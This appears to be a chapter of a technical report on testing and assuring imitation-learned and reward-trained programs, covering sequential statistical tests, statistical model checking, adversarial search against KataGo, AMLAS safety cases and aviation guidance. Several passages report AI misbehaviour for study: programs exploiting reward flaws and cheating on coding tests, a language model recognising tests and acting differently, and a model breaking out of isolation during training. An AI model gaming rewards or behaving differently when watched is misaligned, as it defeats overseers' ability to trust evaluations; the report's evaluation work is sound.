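Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a new program is better than the old one. A standard statistical test requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance. Running more trials and testing again when the result is unclear makes a false positive more likely. If two programs are equally good, a developer who tests at the 5% significance level after every ten trials, up to 100, has about a 19% chance of finding a significant difference at some point.

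Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe a test called STEP that allows a decision after every pair of trials, one for each program. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses the largest number of pairs, $N$, and an acceptable probability $\alpha$ of wrongly declaring the new program better.
2. STEP spreads $\alpha$ evenly over the pairs, so the total probability of a wrong verdict by pair $n$ can't exceed $\alpha n/N$.
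3. For each possible score after $n$ pairs, STEP calculates how likely that score would be if both programs were equally good. It does this for a range of shared success rates, because nobody knows the true one.
4. It marks as many scores as this limit permits as points at which to stop and declare a winner.
5. If the trials reach $N$ without hitting one of these scores, the result is "undecided".

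Suppose $N=100$ and $\alpha=0.05$, and the new program has succeeded and the old one has failed in each of the first five pairs. Two equally good programs would do this with probability at most $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.001, which is below the limit of 0.0025 at that point. After three such pairs, the probability could be as high as 0.016, which is above the limit of 0.0015.

Snyder and colleagues tried this on a robot that folds towels, using two versions from the same training run. The later version's held-out error was only 16% lower, but it succeeded in 92% of 50 trials, compared with 56% for the earlier one. STEP needed about 20 trials of each to detect the difference. The 50 trials repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, so they show little about how well either version folds towels that start in other positions.

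Small differences take far more trials to detect. One program put a carrot on a plate in 68% of trials in one mix of scenes and 59% in another that more often contained distracting objects. STEP and the other sequential tests were still inconclusive after 100 trials of each. Snyder and colleagues estimate that reaching a conclusion would take about 500 if these were the true rates. Robotics papers often use between 10 and 60 trials per setting, so many reported improvements of this size could be due to chance.

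STEP reduced the number of trials by up to 32% compared with earlier sequential tests. It requires pass-or-fail results, and it shows only which program is better, not whether either is good enough to release. For more than two programs, *AnyRank* (2026) concentrates trials on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart, and limits the probability of a wrong ranking no matter when the developer stops testing. In its experiments, it needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other statistically rigorous methods.

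### Evidence that training has not used

Testing a program on new runs with its training reward repeats any errors in the reward that the program has learned to exploit. With the server reward that ignores unfinished requests, testing on a million new requests would confirm precisely that a 0.1-second time-out scores well, but would not measure how many users never got a reply.

Besides the reward, the developer needs a second measure that played no part in training, such as the share of requests that end in a correct reply. Its weaknesses should differ from those of the reward. Two reward models trained on the same human judgements may overrate the same responses, so their agreement is weak evidence that a response is good. The second measure also loses its independence if developers keep using it to choose between programs, because they are then optimising it by hand.

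When a task has a definite answer, the test should recompute it outside the program's reach, as the Reward Hacking Benchmark does, rather than rely on figures the program reports. But a program can reach a correct answer by cheating, so developers also have to search the logs for exploits. Thaman's hand check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but by the $3/n$ rule, up to about 6% of the unflagged runs could still contain one. That is almost as high as the exploit rate the benchmark measured before its environment was hardened.

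Impossible tasks, like the altered coding tests that Khursheed and colleagues used, make exploits much easier to count. But they probably overstate how often a program cheats on ordinary work, where honest solutions exist.

The same training can produce different programs, so developers who want to claim that a training method is reliable have to test programs from several random seeds. Cowling trained four SmolVLA programs on the same 200 demonstrations, and they moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their held-out errors differed by only about 1%. A developer who can run 1,000 trials would learn more about the method by running 100 on each of ten programs, but more about the program due for release by running all 1,000 on it.

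A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) reports that signs of recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one reinforcement-learning run. Good results may therefore reflect how the model behaves in tests rather than in use.

### Simulating a decision model

If developers can write down how the environment works, they can run far more trials in simulation. Deep statistical model checking does this with a Markov decision process, the model of states, actions and transition probabilities that reinforcement learning also uses. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* applies the method to Racetrack, the driving game on a grid. The method has four steps:

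1. Write the task as a Markov decision process in a formal language that a computer can execute.
2. Let the network choose the action in every state. Only chance then remains, and the model becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for what comes next.
3. Simulate many runs and check each one against a stated property, such as "the car reaches the goal without crashing".
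4. Report the share of runs that satisfy the property, together with a margin of error.

For example, on the wet road that Gros and colleagues used, one action in ten has no effect. Suppose the car is moving towards a wall at three squares a step, with exactly three free squares ahead. If it brakes successfully three times in a row, it moves two squares, then one, then none. A failure on any of the three attempts causes a crash, so a program that always brakes here avoids a crash with probability $0.9^3$, or 72.9%.

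A program's behaviour over a whole track is too complicated to work out by hand, so the method estimates it from repeated runs. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, by Hoeffding's inequality. A computer simulating a small game can manage that many, though it would be a lot for a robot.

The method works for both imitators and reward optimisers. For an imitator, it measures results in situations the program itself brings about, instead of accuracy on recordings. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* recommends statistical model checking for this reason, and suggests also simulating the expert to compare the two average rewards. For a reward optimiser, the developer can state the property separately from the reward, so an error in the reward doesn't automatically carry over into the test.

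However, the estimate is only as accurate as the model. If 15% of actions are cancelled on the real road, instead of the 10% in the model, the braking car survives 61.4% of the time, and more simulation of the original model won't correct the error. The need for a formal model also rules out most tasks that involve cameras or conversation.

Testing a reward-trained program in its training simulator creates a further problem, because the program may have learned to exploit the simulator's faults. Developers have also used the method to improve reward-trained programs during training. This may produce better programs, but the results that guided training are no longer an independent check, so the final claim needs new runs, preferably on a separately built model.

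### Searching for rare failures

Random trials are an inefficient way to find a failure that happens once in a million runs. Search-based testing instead uses the result of each trial to choose the next. In the genetic algorithms that Mazouni and colleagues describe, a tester starts with a set of test cases, such as different starting positions for a car and its obstacles. The search runs the program on each case and scores how close the program came to failing. It keeps the cases that came closest, combines and alters them to make new ones, and repeats this until the testing budget runs out. If a car passes within 10 centimetres of a wall from one starting position, the search may find a slightly different position from which it crashes.

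A tester needs some way to recognise a failure. A collision is obvious, but the correct steering angle for a picture often isn't. Metamorphic testing works without knowing the correct answer. The tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, then compares the two outputs. For example, if adding rain to a picture of a road sharply changes the steering angle, at least one of the two angles is probably wrong.

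When a program shares its environment with people or other programs, testers can train an opponent to make it fail. The best-known case is KataGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go mainly by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

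The opponent won with a trick rather than by playing Go well. It drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the ring. The same trick worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Millions of games against ordinary opponents would have correctly put a very low limit on how often KataGo loses to them this way, but that limit would not have applied to this opponent.

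Later work tried to remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences:

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained opponent (%) |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the known attack to KataGo's training | 91 |
| Repeated rounds of training new attackers and retraining against them | 81 |
| Training a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78 |

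Some of the defences worked against the known attacks, so a test with only the old opponents would have suggested that the problem was largely solved. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. Developers therefore have to train a new opponent against the finished program to test a defence properly.

A failure found by search proves that the program can fail, but it doesn't show how often it will fail in use. If the search finds nothing, there is no equivalent of the $3/n$ rule, because the search didn't draw its cases from the conditions of use. The developer can claim only that a search with a stated budget and stated access to the program found no failure. How much searching for failures matters depends on who will encounter the program. A van following an empty road has no opponent, so random trials on similar roads are reasonable evidence, but a public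 chatbot will meet people who look for its weaknesses and share the ones they find.

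## Safety standards and engineering practice

If a fault in the demonstrations or the reward is found only in final tests, the developer may have to start again. Safety engineers therefore build the assurance case alongside the program, starting from what could go wrong in the system around it. The University of York's method for doing this, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), focuses on supervised learning, which includes behaviour cloning. A later version extends it to reward optimisation.

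### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, illustrate the early stages with the part of a driverless car that detects pedestrians. The whole process runs as follows:

1. Decide what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
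2. Turn this into requirements that a developer can measure, such as locating a pedestrian to within 5 pixels, in all the lighting conditions the car will meet.
3. Specify what the data must contain, then produce three separate sets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification.
4. Train candidate models, record the design choices and pick a model using the developers' tests.
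5. Verify that model against the requirements from stage 2, using the verification data.
6. Put the model into the full system, test them together in realistic scenarios and log the model's errors.

Each stage ends with a written argument that links its evidence to a claim, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency-braking component for cars.

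Stage 2 matters because the training data implies only that the model should reproduce the labels. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this requirement is too vague for rare events such as accidents. It also treats all mistakes alike, although reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much more dangerous than reading it as 30.

At stage 3, the team sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For a cloned driver, relevant recordings would come from a camera mounted where the finished car's camera will be. Complete recordings would cover every lighting condition and include recoveries from near the edge of the road. Balance concerns how often each kind of case appears. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

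Accuracy concerns the labels, which for a clone are the demonstrator's actions, so the developer has to ask whether the demonstrator acted well. In one medical study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30% fewer errors when three eye specialists settled disagreements over labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. A developer whose recorded drivers disagree about amber lights could settle the disagreement in a similar way before training.

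Stage 5 of AMLAS suits a pedestrian detector better than a driving policy learned by imitation, because the policy's steering affects its next inputs. A developer who uses AMLAS for such a policy should therefore add closed-loop tests at this stage.

### Plans instead of data sets

A reward optimiser has no fixed data set to inspect, because it generates its own experience. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to this situation as AMLAS-RL. It keeps the six stages, and most of the changes are in stages 2 and 3.

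At stage 2, the requirements apply to sequences of actions. A vehicle that turns towards an obstacle may be safe if it turns away again in time, so the first turn is hard to label as right or wrong. The program's requirements also overlap with those of the whole system. If the program fully controls a vehicle, the two may be identical, but a program that only steers would share responsibility with whatever controls the speed. The team also marks any requirement that conflicts with the main goal, so that whoever writes the reward can add a penalty or a separate constraint.

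At stage 3, the team writes three plans in place of the three data sets:

- The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how each practice run starts and ends, and what the developers will record.
- The internal test plan covers how the developers will evaluate the programs they train.
- The verification plan covers how an independent team will look for failures in the final program. The developers can't see it while they are building the program, which keeps them from tuning the program to its tests.

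The simulator now supplies the data, so it needs its own justification. It must reproduce the real dynamics accurately, cover the full range of operating conditions and give the program inputs like those from the real sensors. To keep the data balanced, training must explore widely and return to important situations. Hawkins and colleagues had already suggested that a simulator might need separate approval, as some software tools do in aviation. Suppose a simulated vehicle can stop within 5 centimetres but the real one needs 9. A program that learned to brake 7 centimetres from an obstacle would pass its simulated tests but hit a real obstacle.

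Imrie and colleagues have the team record the reward function in the development log at stage 4, but advise against treating it as much evidence about overall behaviour. They also note that the reward affects which situations the program explores. Raising the penalty for collisions, for example, could keep the program away from obstacles during training, giving it less practice near them. A developer who changes the reward therefore has to recheck the balance of the training experience.

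### A delivery vehicle with three requirements

Imrie and colleagues apply AMLAS-RL to a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal. There are eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, and the positions of everything are random. The vehicle has 48 range readings and enough energy for 250 steps. Its safety requirements are:

- **SR1:** it reaches the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
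- **SR2:** it spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- **SR3:** it collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

SR2 came from a structured hazard review, which found that about 20 steps in total could put the cargo at substantial risk. SR3 protects the people who would have to retrieve a damaged vehicle.

The developers rewarded progress towards the goal and penalised collisions and time in unsafe zones. They then ran 1,000 trials. The verification team ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to estimate a simplified Markov chain of the vehicle's behaviour, and checked the chain against the requirements with a program called PRISM.

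| Measure | Limit | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near obstacle | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal (%) | at least 60 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions (%) | at most 10 | 7.56 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to stage 3 to revise all three plans. The separate verification plan was useful here because testing only random starts would have made the vehicle appear ready.

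The conclusion about SR3 is the best supported, since collisions in 5.4% of 500 trials put the 95% upper limit on the collision rate at about 7%. The conclusion about SR1 is less certain, because a 60.8% success rate over 500 trials is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. If the true rate were 60.8%, it would take about 10,000 trials to raise the lower limit to 60%. The apparent failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, because a 57.6% success rate over 250 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%.

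SR2 limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests report only an average. If four missions out of five spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the other spent 58, the average would be 15.6, but one mission in five would break the limit. The Markov chain can't show how often this happens either, because its states don't record how many steps the vehicle has already spent in unsafe zones. Adding a counter would allow PRISM to calculate the probability of exceeding the limit.

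The chain agrees closely with the random trials, but this is also weak confirmation because both come from the same program in the same simulator. Imrie and colleagues assume that this simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so the example doesn't test how to justify a simulator. They plan to test this with a physical robot.

The published formulas contain two errors of a kind that a reviewer of an assurance case should look for. The reward formula subtracts a negative cost, so as printed it would reward the vehicle with 10 units for a collision. The definitions used for model checking swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed the first property requires the vehicle to collide at least 60% of the time. The results suggest that both errors are in the text, not the software, but either one in working code could have produced a dangerous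 vehicle or a proof of the wrong property.

At stage 6, the team would test the navigation program as part of a complete delivery. Imrie and colleagues suggest that the vehicle might have learned to always drive in reverse, which could endanger the cargo, depending on how the vehicle carries it. None of the three requirements rules this out, so the error log at this stage has to record sequences of behaviour, which could reveal problems that no requirement covers. If the developers used the log to trace a crash to a particular action, they might add a shield.

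### Questions for designers

Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, are concerned that a conventional safety case can reinforce bias because it starts by affirming that the system is safe. Their SAFE-RL framework instead gives designers 17 questions to answer with evidence, grouped under three goals: readiness for real conditions, risk management, and human control.

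Three researchers each applied SAFE-RL to their own project. The first project kept small drones apart from each other and away from obstacles, and the second planned drone routes to save battery power. The third controlled small ground vehicles, although the paper's summary describes all three as drone applications.

One question was whether the system could detect that the program had entered unfamiliar or hostile situations. The first researcher planned to measure how far each observation was from the training data, and to raise an alarm when certain values passed a threshold. The second admitted having no complete answer, and assumed the drones would already have some kind of anomaly detector. The third used an algorithm based on the system's dynamics. Another question was whether a human overseer would see the states that matter most for safety. The two drone researchers described the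 displays they planned to provide. The third researcher's program had no overseer except the people training it.

The exercise suggests that such questions can expose a missing safeguard while it is still easy to add, but nobody measured whether the finished systems were safer. All three researchers had helped to revise the questions, so they probably found them easier to use than an outside team would.

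### What aviation guidance covers

Neither AMLAS-RL nor SAFE-RL is a legal requirement. In aviation, developers need a regulator's approval, and European guidance covered other kinds of machine learning before it covered reinforcement learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI in 2024. It covers an initial set of machine-learning techniques in applications that assist people or work with them as a team. One challenge it addresses is whether the data sets for training and verification are correct and representative. This question fits a program that learns by imitating a fixed set of recordings better than one that generates its own experience.

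Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also adds a third type of application, advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Regulators will have to consider reinforcement learning and advanced automation together when a reward-optimised program operates with nobody present to correct it.

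Issue 02 is a concept paper, so it is not binding. EASA describes it as a set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and intends it to show applicants what the agency may expect. A separate rulemaking task, RMT.0742, builds on Issue 02 (EASA, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*) and will turn the guidance into general rules and accepted ways of complying. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first proposed rules, from November 2025, were still waiting for EASA's responses to comments, and that a proposal for specific areas of aviation would follow.

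For now, the route to approval is probably clearer for a cloned program than for one trained on reward. A company could clone a reward-trained program to try to use that route, but the clone would inherit any faults in the original, so the assurance case would still have to cover the reward and simulator used to train the original.

Some of the practical detail will come from industry. In Issue 02, EASA planned to complete its accepted ways of complying partly as work progressed on a standard from a joint group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

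### Safety cases for language models

Engineers can usually list a vehicle's hazards before they train anything. This is harder with a general-purpose language model, because its developers discover many of its abilities only after training. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why safety cases from aviation and nuclear power don't transfer easily. Another is that many tasks have no agreed right answer, so developers argue that a model is no worse than the person or system it replaces. That argument depends on the baseline being safe, and the baseline may never have passed a safety assessment.

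Lee and colleagues also point out that companies often build on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. These companies can't freeze the version they assessed, but they can at least record which version each test covered and rerun the most important tests when the model changes.

Some recent safety cases rest on the claim that a model can't do something, such as carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Reward optimisation can soon make such claims false. Suppose a model fails all 1,000 attempts at a task after supervised fine-tuning, which puts the 95% upper limit on its success rate at about 0.3%. If the true rate is 0.2%, reinforcement learning on that task will at first produce two successes in every 1,000 attempts on average, and can build on them until success is common. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests after reinforcement learning, even if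 the model's general knowledge has hardly changed.

With reinforcement learning, some of the risk also arises during training. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to recorded text, so the model takes no actions while it learns. A model learning to use software tools by reinforcement learning acts throughout training, and may do so on real systems if its test environment isn't properly isolated. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a safety case that begins at release would have come too late to prevent it.

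For a reward-trained model, the safety case should therefore cover at least the following:

- what the model can reach during training, and the evidence that the isolation works;
- every training environment and its grader, including any exploits found in them;
- the signs of misconduct that will stop a training run, and who can order the stop.

Developers should write down the conditions for stopping a training run before it starts. Otherwise, they will have to decide whether an exploit is serious when they have the most to lose by stopping. They also need to decide which saved version of the model to return to after removing a faulty environment, because the latest version may already have learned the exploit.

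### Programs that keep learning in use

At one new model every five minutes, MSN's news system would produce about 105,000 a year, far too many for people to approve one by one. Imrie and colleagues describe a proposal by Bragg and Habli (2018) to base the safety argument for adaptive systems on safe reconfiguration, fail-safe transitions and continuous monitoring.

Engineers already use change control, a procedure for deciding which changes may go live and who must approve them. For a learning bandit, people can approve the learning process instead of each model. In the server example, an engineer would approve the permitted time-outs, the inputs, the reward, the learning algorithm and the minimum probability of trying each time-out. The learner may then change its rule any number of times within those limits. Adding a 0.1-second time-out or changing how the reward counts failed requests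 would need new approval.

An automatic check can also reject a model whose estimated reward is too low. As with repeated off-policy tests, the checks must share a single limit on the total chance of error. A 5% limit split evenly over 105,000 checks allows each one about a one in two million chance of error. The number of records that Hoeffding's inequality requires grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the chance of error allowed per check, so it grows much more slowly than the number of checks.

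Suppose the reward is between 0 and 1, and the server tries every time-out at least 5% of the time. A single check with a 5% chance of error and a margin of 0.1 needs about 60,000 records. The much stricter check needs about 290,000, which a server could collect in five minutes only if it handled nearly 1,000 requests a second. If it updates hourly, about 70 requests a second are enough. The model must not have trained on any of these records, so each model has to wait for new records before it goes live.

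This check relies on the next hour being like the last, so developers also need an alarm that doesn't depend on the reward. If the share of requests that get a correct reply falls below a set limit, the server goes back to a fixed default rule. Always using the default rule for a small share of requests makes it easier to tell a bad model from a general fault, because a general fault would affect those requests too.

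Restoring an old model may not be enough if the bad model learned from faulty data. Suppose a software update starts recording failed requests as having zero delay. Very short time-outs then score well, so the model learns to use them. If engineers restore yesterday's model but leave the faulty records in place, it will learn to do so again. They also need to remove those records, which is possible only if they logged the software and model versions that produced each one.

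### Matching the evidence to the circumstances

A project's circumstances determine which evidence is available and which its developers have to create. Many projects will fit more than one row of this table.

| Circumstance | Evidence needed for an imitator | Evidence needed for a reward optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| There is a reliable demonstrator | The demonstrator's own results on the task, recordings that include recoveries, and closed-loop tests of the clone | A comparison with the demonstrator's results, and tests in situations that the demonstrator would have avoided |
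| The goal is easy to measure | The same measure applied to both the demonstrator and the clone | A second measure that training did not use, and a search of the logs for exploits |
| There is a trusted simulator | Simulated runs with the clone in control, and a smaller number of real trials | Evidence that the simulator is accurate in the situations the trained program seeks out, and final tests on real equipment or a separately built simulator |
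| Rare but severe harms are possible | Constructed examples of dangerous situations, and a proof or a shield, because ordinary recordings contain too few accidents | A limit on harm stated separately from the reward, isolation during training, and a proof or a shield |
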